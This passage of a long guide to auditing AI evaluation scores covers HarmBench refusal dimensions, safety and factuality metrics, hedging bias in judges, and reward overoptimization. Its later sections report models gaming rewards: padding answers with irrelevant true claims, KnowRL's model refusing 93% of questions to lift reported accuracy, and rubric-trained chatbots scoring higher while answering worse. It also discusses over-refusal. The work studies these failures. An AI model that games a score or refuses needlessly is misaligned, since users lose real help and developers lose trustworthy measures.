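The researchers first compared the correlations between items with those in random data that had the same pass rates. If a single tendency explained the results, only one pattern of correlation should have stood out from chance, but several did. They then fitted statistical models to 80% of the results and used them to predict the rest. In all five random splits of the data, a model with a separate dimension for each of the three groups predicted better than any model with one dimension. Dividing the items into seven topics, such as cybercrime and harassment, worked about equally well (a prediction error of 0.255, compared with 0.258 for the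 three groups), so the analysis doesn't establish how many dimensions there are.

Of the three tendencies, refusing direct requests and refusing requests inside a scenario were the most closely related, with a correlation of 0.79. The copyright dimension correlated 0.45 with the first and 0.60 with the second. This may be because, as Stewart and colleagues suggest, whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorized the text in training, which has little to do with recognizing a dangerous request.

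To check whether copyright explained the whole result, they removed the copyright items. Separating direct requests from scenarios still improved the predictions in all five splits, but only from 0.293 to 0.278. There is therefore strong evidence for treating copyright separately, but weaker evidence for separating direct requests from scenarios.

The last check compared OpenAI and Anthropic models. If HarmBench measured one tendency, models from the two developers with the same overall tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass any given item, but on 13 items they weren't. When the researchers matched models separately within each of the three groups of items, only one such item remained. Much of the apparent difference between developers may therefore come from adding unlike items together. But the matching used the same items being tested, so it could also have hidden real differences.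 The comparison also included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models.

HELM Safety gets nearly all its information about refusal of harmful requests from HarmBench, because the other three benchmarks are saturated. A quarter of HarmBench is about copyright. Two hypothetical models show what this can hide.

| Model | Direct and scenario items passed | Copyright items passed | HarmBench score |
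| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 35% | 0.80 |
| B | 75% | 95% | 0.80 |

Model B gives harmful help five times as often as model A, but their scores are the same.

The audit is limited by its judges as well as its small pool of related models. It used HELM's judges instead of HarmBench's original classifier, and one of them was the same version of GPT-4o that strongly preferred apologetic copies in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test. An item passed only if the second judge also gave it full marks, which offers some protection, but wording could still have influenced which items a model passed.

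### Does the score follow safety training or model size?

Sometimes an auditor has no trustworthy safety labels. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for Norwegian public services in *When No Benchmark Exists*. They checked whether scores changed when they should, comparing ordinary chatbots with versions of the same size altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. One language model questioned each chatbot over several turns, and another judged the conversation.

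With capable enough questioners and judges, the overall safety score separated the two versions well. When one test run of each version was picked at random, the ordinary chatbot scored higher 89% to 100% of the time, depending on the models.

The researchers then applied the method to Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic whose judge scores conversations on 38 dimensions. They added a second comparison, between a small chatbot and a larger one, both with their safeguards intact. A dimension whose score changes only in the first comparison responds to safety training, and one whose score changes only in the second responds to size.

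| What changed the score | Number of dimensions | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the safeguards | 4 | Cooperation with human misuse |
| Model size | 4 | Realism of the scenario |
| Both | 6 | Concerning, disappointing |
| Neither | 3 | Over-refusal, funniness |
| Rarely or never came up | 21 | |

"Unprompted bizarre behavior" shows why the first comparison is necessary. For two of the three sizes of chatbot, the score was no better than chance at telling the ordinary version from the altered one, and it seems to have followed size instead. Yet it was stable and depended far more on which chatbot was under test than on the questioner or judge, so an auditor who checked only those properties might have trusted it as a safety measure.

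"Concerning" separated the two versions almost perfectly, and the small chatbot also scored worse on it. That isn't necessarily a fault in the score, because the small chatbot may really have behaved worse. To find out, an auditor would have to compare individual responses that contain the same amount of harmful help.

The more serious limitation is that the altered chatbots differ from the originals in their tendency to refuse. A score that detected only refusals would easily pass this test, so passing doesn't show that a score measures safety more broadly. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't cover all unsafe behavior. An auditor could add a chatbot that refuses more harmless requests than the original but gives just as much harmful help. If it gets a higher "safety" score than the original, the score is responding to refusals.

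The results for individual dimensions also come from only eight Norwegian scenarios, and other scenarios might have activated some of the 21 dimensions that rarely or never came up. Over-refusal, for instance, hardly changed when the safeguards were gone, perhaps because the scenarios included few harmless requests for the chatbots to refuse.

The overall score also depended on the questioner. The strongest questioner pushed the ordinary chatbots' scores so low that the differences between them almost disappeared. A "safety" score from a conversation like this is only comparable with scores from conversations that used the same questioner.

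### A refusal score can be valid under its own name

Despite this evidence, a developer may still want to measure refusal, for instance to check whether a company's chatbot declines certain requests. A simple score can do this if it is labeled only as a measure of refusal. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, reports a "refusal rate", the share of responses that contain a phrase from a fixed list, and has a judge rate harmfulness separately.

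The narrower name still needs evidence. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical, so a list of phrases would catch most of them. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons, so the same list could miss many of their refusals. The list would also count a response as a refusal if it refuses in its first sentence and then complies. Human raters for *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used a broader definition of refusal, which included responses that seem helpful but withhold the main information. The two "refusal rates" could differ considerably for the same chatbot, so the developer should state which one it means, perhaps by calling the phrase-based rate "refusal phrases".

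A "safety" score also has to be used narrowly. A high refusal rate is good on harmful requests and bad on harmless ones, so the developer should report the two rates separately. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on African languages, goes further and distinguishes justified refusals, unjustified refusals and harmful help, including help that comes with a disclaimer or a partial refusal.

In training, a developer can use a refusal score to penalize refusals of harmless prompts, as Lee and colleagues did, and a different score to cover harm. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give each score. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that early versions weighted safety and over-refusal about equally, and the chatbot swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The researchers settled on a much larger weight for safety. That choice depends on how many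 unnecessary refusals a developer will accept to prevent one harmful answer, and validating the scores can't determine that number.

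## Find out what a "factuality" score responds to

The standard way to score the factuality of a long response is the claim-by-claim check described earlier. A language model splits the response into short claims and compares each one with evidence from the web or a chosen source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who Ada Lovelace was. The response makes eight claims, and two are wrong: that she was born in Paris (it was London) and that she died at 46 (it was 36). The score is 6/8, or 75%. If the chatbot adds twelve claims like "London is the capital of England", the score rises to 18/20, or 90%, but the reader still gets the wrong birthplace and age at death. A chatbot can also raise its score by saying less, since a response that says only "She was English" gets 1/1, or 100%.

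In both cases, the score doesn't measure whether a claim is relevant or whether anything important is missing. A factuality score can also be based on bad evidence or respond to style rather than truth, and each fault needs its own test.

| Fault | Example | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong evidence | The search finds nothing about a true but obscure fact | Check the same claims against another source, and have people check a sample |
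| Incomplete coverage | Irrelevant facts raise the score, and omissions don't lower it | Add true but irrelevant claims, then delete the most important ones |
| Style taken for truth | A confident mistake beats a hedged correct answer | Add "I'm not certain, but" to right and wrong answers |

### How FActScore handled irrelevant claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) developed this kind of score for biographies. Annotators split chatbots' biographies of 183 people into claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

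The score gives every claim equal weight and leaves out responses that decline to answer. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the time and InstructGPT 0.5%, which probably helped ChatGPT. Min and colleagues acknowledged that a chatbot could raise its score by abstaining or by stating fewer facts. They recommended reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score. One of their examples is a biography of Mary I of England that is mostly accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

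Padding was less of a problem in the original version, because annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant. Of InstructGPT's total, they marked 14.0% as irrelevant, 42.3% as supported and 43.2% as unsupported, and the remaining 0.5% was abstentions. The published score of 42.5% is 42.3 divided by 99.5, the sum of all three labels, so irrelevant claims must have counted against the chatbot. The automated version uses a language model to label each claim only as true or false, so a true but irrelevant claim can count in the chatbot's favor.

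### When the evidence is wrong

A claim-based score measures whether the evidence supports a claim, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had labeled unsupported. Seven had been given that label based on the Wikipedia page as a whole, often because the page didn't mention something that it should have if the claim were true. One of these was that an actor had given money to charities, which could easily be true without appearing on the page. Annotators had mislabeled another three.

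A factuality score can depend more on the source used to check claims than on which chatbot is being scored. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked the same biographies against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. For every model that wrote full biographies, the share of claims rated as supported was about 20 percentage points lower with Wikipedia. Two models scored below the untrained model with web search but above it with Wikipedia.

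To check VeriScore, the claim-based scorer used in the study, two of the researchers also labeled 300 claims without seeing its results. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Its scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. A developer who trained a model on them could discourage it from making true statements that are hard to look up.

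Errors on individual claims can also cancel out in an average. Min and colleagues compared automatic checkers based on ChatGPT and on a small Llama model. ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims, but most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia didn't support. The best Llama checker wrongly accepted some claims and wrongly rejected others, so its average scores for responses from InstructGPT and ChatGPT were closer to the human scores. Accurate averages can be good enough for ranking chatbots, but in training each response gets its own reward, so errors on individual claims matter more.

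A developer could replace the judge that checks the evidence with a model trained for the task. In Gehrmann's comparison on 7,793 news summaries from the SEAHORSE dataset, a dedicated model matched human labels better than the judges, which received the same instructions as the human raters. The judges still did better than a general-purpose model for deciding whether one text follows from another, so they may be the best option when a developer has no labeled data.

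Gehrmann tested prompted judges rather than trained reward models, and only on detecting whether an article supported a summary. A dedicated model that does well at this task could still give a high score to a summary that repeats the article's mistakes.

### Adding rewards for relevance and completeness

Early work on separate rewards showed that factuality, relevance and completeness interact closely. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had people mark irrelevant parts, unsupported facts and missing information in answers based on supplied passages. They trained a reward model on each kind of error and used all three to train T5, a small language model. They then repeated the training with one reward removed at a time.

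| Rewards used in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, T5 copied long stretches of the passages, and the completeness score nearly tripled. Without the factuality reward, T5 answered directly and made things up. Each reward therefore did something the other two did not. But the scores in the table come from the same reward models used to train T5, so any flaws in those models also affect the scores.

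The factuality model probably rewarded copying from the passage to some degree. It classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, and many of its mistakes were on sentences that paraphrased the passage. An auditor could test for this by paraphrasing correct sentences and checking whether the score falls.

The "factuality" score also depended on the weight of a different reward. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2, the factuality score rose from 0.760 to 0.860 and the answers got longer. A sample of 30 questions suggested that the longer answers really were more factual, but less focused. A higher "factuality" score after a change like this may mean only that the model is quoting more, not that it has learned more facts.

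Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried a similar combination for questions without supplied passages. Their reward for a response in the required format was:

S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × J

S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if a judge prefers the response over one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights for detail and relevance.

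The researchers added 1 to T to avoid dividing by zero, but this also penalizes very short answers. The one-claim answer about Ada Lovelace now scores 1/2 (0.50), while the original scores 6/9 (0.67). The padded answer scores highest, at 18/21 (0.86).

In early experiments, the model padded its answers. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers therefore tested different combinations of the three terms, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with the original model's, and the win rate is how often it judged the trained model's response better.

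| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per response | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supported share | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Supported share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Supported share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

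The model with the best factuality results had the lowest win rate. Rewarding detail made its answers look more accurate and informative, but the researchers found that it had added general statements barely relevant to the question. The relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered the supported share by only 1.6 points.

This is the best evidence here that a relevance term can work, but no person checked the results. The relevance term also depends on which response is judged better overall, so the higher win rate may partly reflect better writing. To isolate relevance, an auditor could compare responses that differ only in whether they contain off-topic facts.

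### Five training methods under the same conditions

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others. The original papers used different models, questions and scoring rules, so their results were not comparable. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and tested the resulting models on 1,817 short questions, 495 biography prompts and 253 other requests for factual information. VeriScore checked each claim in the long responses against ten web search results, and GPT-4o graded the short answers.

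The table shows what each method rewards and how its model did on the 490 biographies in the final comparison. In the last column, a language model has filtered out claims that don't address the prompt.

| Method | What it rewards | Claims per biography | Supported share | After relevance filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | Supported share | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
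| FactAlign | Supported share combined with the number of supported claims | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | Correct answers, refusals and correct format | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | Supported share and relevance | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | Matching a short reference answer, adjusted for whether the model seems to know it | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH had the highest share of supported claims because its biographies averaged three words. On the other factual requests, most of its answers contained no checkable claim. VeriScore gave those answers 0, so FAITH's average was 10.1%, the lowest of the models compared. Excluding those answers raises its average to 78.1%, the highest.

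None of the five methods made the model substantially more factual. The only other significant gain was on biographies, where FactGRPO scored 0.017 higher, after the relevance filter, on a measure that combines the share of claims that were supported with the number of supported claims. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy fell by about 18 points with FactGRPO and about 25 with FAITH.

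KnowRL shows how a factuality metric can improve while the model gives fewer correct answers. It rewards a correct answer with 2 points, a refusal with 1 and a wrong answer with −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 questions. It refused 93.0% of them, up from 10.2% for the model it started from, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Reported accuracy still rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, but only because the calculation excluded refusals.

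### Did training teach the models to pad?

Amatya and colleagues call a claim "filler" if the evidence supports it but it doesn't address the prompt. About two-fifths of the long responses contained filler for every training method except FAITH. For biographies, the count was 178 to 223 of 490 responses per method.

FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of filler claims. In a first training run, which omitted the relevance term, the model responded to a request for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez by saying it had no information about him and describing what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 for supported claims. A biography with the untrained model's average counts, 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6, would score 0.42. The relevance term can add at most 0.1, far too little to close that gap.

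So a model could score well by padding, but it's less clear that training taught the models to do so. FactGRPO had filler in 36% of its biographies, the bottom of the range. On biographies, the relevance filter lowered FactGRPO's score by 4.1 points and the untrained model's by 6.8. On the other factual requests, it lowered FactGRPO's score by 15.3 points and the untrained model's by 12.7. Padding may therefore have decreased in biographies and increased in responses to the other requests.

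The researchers also scored each model's responses with each method's reward. If the rewards all measured factuality, they should broadly agree, and each should score the model trained with it higher than the untrained model. This table shows how the responses compared under each reward. It leaves out FAITH's responses because they were so short.

| Reward | Its own model's score minus the untrained model's | Whose responses scored highest |
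| --- | --- | --- |
| FLAME | −0.09 | The untrained model |
| FactAlign | +0.05 | FactAlign |
| KnowRL | +0.004, not a significant difference | FLAME |
| FactGRPO | +1.03 | FactGRPO |
| FAITH | Not compared | FLAME |

Only FactAlign's and FactGRPO's rewards clearly scored their own models highest. FactGRPO's did so because every other model failed its format check and got −1, so the result is not evidence about factuality. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards give higher scores for length, format or brevity instead of the factuality that their benchmarks measure. The five "factuality" rewards score different responses highest, which makes this a jingle problem (one name used for different things).

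However, the rewards may not be the only cause of the poor results. Most of the methods first trained the model on example answers, and the later training with rewards or preferences changed its supported share by less than three points. FAITH's biographies had already shrunk from 274 words to three after the first stage.

The reproduction also used less training than some of the original papers. It trained FactGRPO about a tenth as much, so its failure to match the published 23-point gain is weak evidence against the original result. It also trained each method only once on the common model. In a separate test, the version of FactAlign released by its developers did improve on its starting model, by 2.7 points on a combined measure of supported share and coverage.

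### Do relevance filters and coverage terms work?

A relevance filter removes irrelevant claims before the score is calculated. In the reproduction, for models that answered at length, this lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on the other factual requests. The real effect of irrelevant claims is smaller, because the filter removed too much. Where the two human annotators agreed, its decisions were correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Training with this filter might also discourage useful details.

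Adding a relevance term to the reward has had mixed results. It raised the win rate in the original FactGRPO experiments, but Amatya and colleagues compared training with and without it and found no measurable benefit. They used only a tenth as much training, and the term contributed about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. A larger weight might have worked better, but neither paper tested one.

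Coverage terms are supposed to stop a model from raising its score by saying less. A common one divides the number of supported claims by a target K, with a maximum of 1. The F1 score then combines the supported share P with this coverage figure C:

F1 = 2PC / (P + C)

With a target of 20 claims, the answers about Ada Lovelace get these scores.

| Answer | Supported share | Coverage | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
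| Original | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| With twelve irrelevant claims | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "She was English" | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The very short answer no longer scores highest, but padding now raises the score even more, because the formula counts irrelevant facts as coverage. The score also depends on the target number of claims, which researchers often set to the median number made by the models they are comparing. Raising the target from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1 on the same biographies from 0.442 to 0.331. An auditor who compares F1 scores from two papers needs to check that both used the same target.

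Repetition can inflate both parts of the formula. One biography from the reproduction included two nearly identical statements that a woman was a community leader, and VeriScore counted them as separate supported claims. *Core* (2024) recommends testing scorers on repetitive responses and on responses full of obvious facts.

Informative answers can score lower because they tend to be longer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that longer responses have a smaller share of supported claims, mainly because models run out of facts they know. A developer should therefore compare responses of similar length, or show how the supported share changes with length.

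A better coverage measure would start with the facts an answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) compares the response with a list of facts from outside sources, each weighted by relevance and importance. Adding "London is the capital of England" to an answer about Ada Lovelace would not raise its coverage score, while leaving out her work on Charles Babbage's computing machine would lower it a lot. The measure can only be as good as the list, so experts should check the list before anyone scores the responses.

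Another approach is to require every part of a response to be both correct and necessary. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) added this requirement to training that previously rewarded only coverage of a rubric. It reports a better balance between coverage and overall quality than other rubric-based methods. Since a language model checks the facts, this method still needs the tests for wrong evidence.

### When hedging lowers the score

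Judges often don't notice when someone deletes a hedge from a scientific claim, but they can also overreact when someone adds one to a correct answer. Whether a hedge should affect the score depends on the definition of factuality. If factuality means the share of claims that are true, "I think it was 1815" and "It was 1815" should get the same score. If it means well-calibrated confidence, the hedge should raise the score when the answer is wrong and may lower it when the answer is right.

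*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested the first definition. Five LLM judges saw a question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and decided whether the chatbot was right. They also judged versions of the chatbot's answer with added expressions of confidence or doubt. These are the results for GPT-4's correct answers.

| Judge | Accepted in plain wording | Accepted with added confidence | Accepted with added doubt |
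| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Most judges accepted an answer less often if it expressed doubt, and usually a little less often if it expressed added confidence. They seem to have preferred plain statements to any comment on certainty. Human judges hardly reacted. In a smaller test with 100 answers, they were 87.3% accurate on the plain versions and 87.0% accurate on the doubtful ones.

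Some hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", were strong enough that a strict judge could reasonably treat them as declining to answer. The judge models are also old. But the effect was large enough to reverse a comparison between chatbots. Llama 3 70B, which barely penalized doubt in the first test, picked the stronger of two chatbots 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added doubt to that chatbot's responses.

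Reward models from 2025 have a similar problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models and an older one on questions with known answers. They reasoned that a good reward model should rank four versions of an answer in this order:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at choosing the correct answer over a wrong one also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct one began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". These models return a single overall reward with no "factuality" label, but an auditor can run the same four-way test (correct or wrong, direct or hedged) on a score that has one.

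The researchers also tested a repair that doesn't require retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal representations of hedged answers and subtracted the average for direct answers with the same content. The difference is a direction that roughly corresponds to hedging, and they removed it from the representation before calculating the reward.

Suppose a representation has one number for correctness and one for hedging, and the head weights them by 1 and −2. A hedged correct answer gets 1 − 2 = −1, and a direct wrong one gets 0. If the hedging number is removed, the correct answer scores higher, 1 to 0.

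This repair reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models and left their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, at 70.1%. The repaired models still scored direct answers higher than hedged ones on questions where they could identify the correct answer, and scored hedged answers higher where they couldn't.

A harder test was whether the reward models matched confidence to accuracy. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and checked whether the reward models preferred higher confidence on questions they got right. They also removed directions associated with the confidence labels, varying the strength of the removal. The table gives the correlations between preferred confidence and correctness.

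| Reward model | Before repair | Half strength | Full strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The full repair more than doubled the correlation for the first model but made the other two worse, probably because it removed useful information about confidence along with the bias. A developer would have to choose the repair's strength separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers. The questions in this experiment had short, checkable answers, so the best strength for long responses could be different.

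Correcting one bias can create another. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, trained not to favor long responses, too often preferred a concise wrong solution to a wordy correct one. A correction like ArmoRM's verbosity penalty could have the same side effect, so an auditor should test long and short versions of both correct and incorrect answers.

Agreement with the user was harder to fix. The researchers took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favored the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement reduced these errors but caused other problems, such as making the models less likely to favor the user's answer when it was right. A test of a "factuality" score should therefore include users who are wrong, such as one who writes, "Ada Lovelace was born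 in Paris, wasn't she?"

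## Test the score again after training against it

A "safety" score can pass every test so far and still fail once a developer trains a chatbot to raise it. Those tests used responses from people or existing chatbots. Training produces new kinds of responses and favors the ones that score highest, including any that score well for reasons unrelated to safety, so the earlier test results may not apply to them.

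### A score made of safety and style

Suppose a "safety" score gives an answer one point for each danger it handles correctly and one point for each cautious phrase, such as "please be careful". Handling a danger takes medical knowledge, but adding a phrase takes none, so training raises the number of phrases much faster. If the two vary independently, the correlation between the score and safety is:

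correlation = SD of safety / √(SD of safety² + SD of style²)

| | Average safety | Average style | Average score | SD of safety | SD of style | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Early in training | 5.5 | 3 | 8.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Late in training | 5.5 | 9 | 14.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.45 |

The average score has more than doubled, but the answers are only slightly safer. The correlation falls because the chatbot learns to add many more phrases to some answers than to others, so style accounts for more of the variation in scores.

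The problem gets worse if the phrases replace useful advice. If each phrase beyond the original average of one lowered safety by a quarter of a point, average safety late in training would be 3.5, lower than before training, and the correlation would be 0.12. The average score would still be 12.5, about twice what it was at the start.

The correlation doesn't always reveal the problem. If the chatbot added exactly nine phrases to every answer, style would no longer vary, and the score would correlate perfectly with safety. But the score would still be useless for comparing the new chatbot with the old one. An auditor therefore has to check both whether the score still ranks the new responses correctly and whether average safety rose along with the average score.

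*Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that a score correlates with the true goal on the original model's behavior. It defines reward hacking as training on that score and ending up with less of the true goal than the original model achieved. In the example, most of the training was wasted on the chatbot with 5.5 points of safety, but only the one with 3.5 is reward hacking by this definition.

### The true score rises, then falls

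*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens, using a large reward model in place of human raters, who were too expensive to use at every stage. The researchers trained smaller reward models on preferences determined by the large model's "gold" scores. They then optimized a chatbot's responses against each smaller model and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

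One way to optimize is to generate n responses and keep the one that scores highest. For this method, the gain in the gold score followed a simple curve:

gain = d(α − βd)

d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected responses have moved from the chatbot's usual ones. α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve with a similar rise and fall.

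Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from responses unlike those the reward model trained on, such as answers much longer than any in its training data. Random error in the score can't explain it. If a score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true value accounts for a fixed share of any advantage in score, and that share is the score's reliability. In the safety example before training, safety has a variance of 4 and style, which acts as the noise, has a variance of 1, so the share is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. An answer that scores five points above average is therefore about four points safer than average, and choosing higher-scoring answers always helps.

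More training data delays the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K is well above log M, more optimization doesn't help and may do harm. Because M appears inside a logarithm, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum benefit by only about 11%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments.

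Both papers used a reward model as the gold standard, so their results leave out the errors that human raters make. They also studied overall preference, so a "safety" score could fail sooner or later than these curves suggest. That is a reason to measure it directly.

### Rubric scores go up and answers get worse

Each criterion in a rubric covers something specific, which might seem to make rubrics harder to exploit than one overall score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot on rubrics for medical and science questions, with one judge supplying the reward. Every 25 steps, three stronger judges from different companies graded the chatbot's new responses on the same rubrics. The researchers then calculated the share of criteria newly satisfied according to the training judge that all three outside judges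 rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Most of the apparent progress late in training with the weaker judge was false. The judge often gave full credit when a response met half of a two-part criterion, implied a point without stating it, or only discussed the right topic. The stronger judge made these mistakes about one-seventh as often.

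A better judge solved only part of the problem. The researchers compared the original chatbot with a version trained on medical questions under the stronger judge. The three outside judges preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained version gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

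Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics relied too heavily on criteria that reward a response for containing something. Those criteria made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. A factuality reward that credits filler has a similar problem. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the balance. They also trained each version only once, and no people rated the final responses.

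*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested another explanation, that adding up the criteria lets easy ones make up for important ones. A chatbot might get as many points for reminding a patient to drink water as for recognizing an emergency. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and graded it on two sets of criteria from a health benchmark. One set resembled the training rubrics. The other, which they kept out of training, contained physician-written criteria for whether a response made the right decision for the patient.

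| Reward | Score on rubrics like those in training | Score on physicians' criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with added failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

A developer who looked only at the rubric score would have seen a modest improvement. In one case, a user wrote, "My baby has a fever," and the chatbot's reply ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. A version with answers 42% shorter scored only 27.1 on the physicians' criteria, so length wasn't the main cause.

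In a repeat of the experiment, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps.

Changing how the criteria combined, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that addition was part of the problem. But every trained version in the table still scored well below the original model, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could account for some of the rest. The original model's 54.1 may also be too high to be a fair baseline, since its answers were conservative and missed most of the other criteria. The physicians wrote the standard but didn't judge the responses, which the same language model graded on both sets of criteria.

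The researchers could have predicted much of this from the edits described earlier, which they made before training to the original model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore lose its key advice, name a relevant item without discussing it, and still score about six points higher. An auditor who finds a pattern like this should expect a model trained against the score to exploit it.

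The outcome depends on the subject. Training on summed criteria lowered this kind of held-out score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not explain the improvement in writing. A score that still works after training on one kind of task therefore needs to be tested again after training on another.

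A composite score can also hide losses in its parts. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubrics into separate dimensions and found that some dimension scores consistently fell as the total rose. A developer should therefore plot each labeled score throughout training. These plots won't show the loss of a quality that has no score, so an outside measure is still necessary.

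### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can look for weaknesses before spending money on training. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, audited general-purpose rubrics from six sources. Four were existing methods that derive criteria from human preferences, one derived them from a description of the task, and the last was their own method, which also uses preferences. The audit had four parts:

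- **Structure.** Three language models checked whether each criterion was well written, for example whether it covered a single behavior and had clear limits.
- **Reliability.** The researchers measured whether different judges agreed, whether one judge repeated its verdicts, and whether paraphrasing a criterion changed the results.
- **Preference fit.** They checked how often the criteria applied, how many distinct qualities they captured, and how well a judge using them predicted people's choices.
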